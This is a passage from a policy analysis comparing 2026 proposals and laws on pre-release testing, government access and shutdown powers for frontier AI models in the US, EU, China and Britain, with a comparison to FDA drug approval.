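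OpenAI proposed a compulsory test with a deadline in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order. Khan (2026) reproduces the proposal and examines it clause by clause in a commentary with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

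A developer could not decline this test, though it can decline the request in Executive Order 14409. But the amount of testing would depend on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had three teams that each needed 30 days per model, it could evaluate about 36 models a year. If five developers each released a covered model every 69 days, the gap between Anthropic's two autumn releases, they would release about 26 models a year, so CAISI would seem to have enough staff.

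Developers don't space their releases evenly, though. If all five submitted a model in the same week, with a 30-day limit, CAISI could fully test three, and the other two would be released untested. Or it could give each model 18 days of a team's time and meet every deadline. That would look better in an annual report, but no model would get a full evaluation. A developer that expected a bad result could also choose to submit in a busy month.

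Khan argues that the requirement binds least when CAISI is most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, two extra weeks would raise each model's share from 18 days to 26. More staff alone would not solve another problem she points out, the lack of an agreed way to measure two of the dangers OpenAI wants companies to assess: loss of control and how far AI is speeding up its own development.

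Automatic permission prevents officials from blocking a model simply by never finishing the test, and it protects companies from delays caused by Congress failing to fund the agency. But it also removes a reason for developers to want CAISI well funded, since their models can go on sale either way.

Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan compares it to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. It is the strictest of these approaches. Under it, a shortage of testers would delay models instead of letting them through, unless the law also set a time limit.

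### Shutdown powers and the defence bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply mainly after release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

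The sponsors and the press differ on what would trigger an order under the kill switch bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which could justify an order before any harm occurs. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) describes orders issued when a deployed model causes such harm, and fines of up to $20 million a day for defying them. In either case, an order could not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

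Moran had also introduced a bill in late June that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Another bill, H.R. 9363, would provide for voluntary standards and federal evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, according to the text before the House Science Committee.

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, so it's an obvious place to put a testing rule. Last year's act requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing the AI it builds or buys, including testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. This affects developers as suppliers to the Pentagon, but doesn't require them to share every new model.

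The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, lists a pilot programme on data security for AI systems in its title on research and testing, but no section in that title is named for testing commercial models before release. An earlier subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which suggests that some members were more worried about the military getting models too late. A separate Senate bill, which concerns models the Pentagon already uses, would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

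### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report to officials and give them access to models on demand. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold for "systemic risk". It must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It does not have to give officials the model before release.

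The Commission's AI Office can later demand access to a model, including its source code, if the company's documents aren't enough to establish whether it has complied, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and a deadline. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on developers.

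Developers of these models must comply with the Act, and the EU's voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to show that they do. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each covered model, normally by the time they put it on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined and has to show compliance in some other way.

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Legally this is a filing, but in practice a company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it before opening the service to the public.

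The accompanying technical standard requires at least 90% of a model's answers to be acceptable in a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content, which has little to do with whether a model can hack a bank's systems. The measures exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

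Britain still relies on requests to developers. UK AISI has tested many leading models, but no statute entitles it to access them. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated agreed principles should come before a British bill.

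The table gives the strongest duty that each law or proposal places on a developer before release.

| Law or proposal | Step on the ladder | Who examines the model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report | The developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Report | The developer | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Report | Licensed private auditors | Discussion draft |
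| FRONTIER Act | Report | The developer, auditors and licensed verifiers | Not passed |
| S. 2938 | Access | Department of Energy | Not passed |
| OpenAI's proposal | Access | CAISI | Not a bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None; a shutdown power | No examiner before release | Not passed |
| EU AI Act | Report | The developer; the AI Office on demand | In force |
| China's interim measures | Close to licensing | The developer, then the regulator | In force |
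| Britain | Request | UK AISI | No statute |

### What medicines approval can teach

Kevin Hassett's comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is useful because its drug approval process is a strict licensing system that companies can plan around. The law sets the standard of evidence, and the FDA publishes guidance on how to meet it. The agency aims to decide most standard applications for new drugs within 10 months of accepting them for review. If it turns a drug down, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

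A developer facing the early-access process has a time limit but no published threshold, grounds for objection or way to appeal. The FRONTIER Act would provide reasons, deadlines and an appeal for emergency orders. Its standard for acceptable risk, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, is vaguer. The FDA makes a similar judgement about a particular drug for a particular disease, but nobody has a comparable way to weigh all the possible uses of a general-purpose model.

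The FDA once had a default much like the one OpenAI proposes. Under a 1938 law, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval.

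Reviews later became slow, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. The companies had reason to accept the fees because they couldn't sell a drug until the FDA finished reviewing it. AI developers would have less reason to pay for CAISI's evaluators if a missed deadline let them release the model anyway.

Drug approval is a poor guide to the timing of model reviews. Anthropic could release four models during one 10-month review at 69 days between releases. A drug's formula also stays the same after approval, while a developer may change a model, its filters or its tools every week. The FDA's rules on later changes partly address this problem. Drug makers need approval before major changes, can make some moderate ones after 30 days' notice, and list minor ones in a yearly report. For medical devices that use AI, the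 agency can approve a plan for future changes in advance. A law on frontier models could similarly require a new test only after a large gain in ability or a change to the safeguards.

Testing a model also differs from a drug trial because attackers adapt. If a side effect appears in 1% of trial patients, doctors can expect roughly that rate in similar patients, but a jailbreak that works in 1% of attempts won't stay at 1% once attackers find it and share it. A test result can therefore become obsolete without any change to the model.

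The hardest difference to legislate around is that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. The FDA can get a dangerous drug off pharmacy shelves, and anyone who wants to make more needs ingredients and a factory. A withdrawal order can't remove the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a law modelled on medicines approval would have to rely almost entirely on the review before release.
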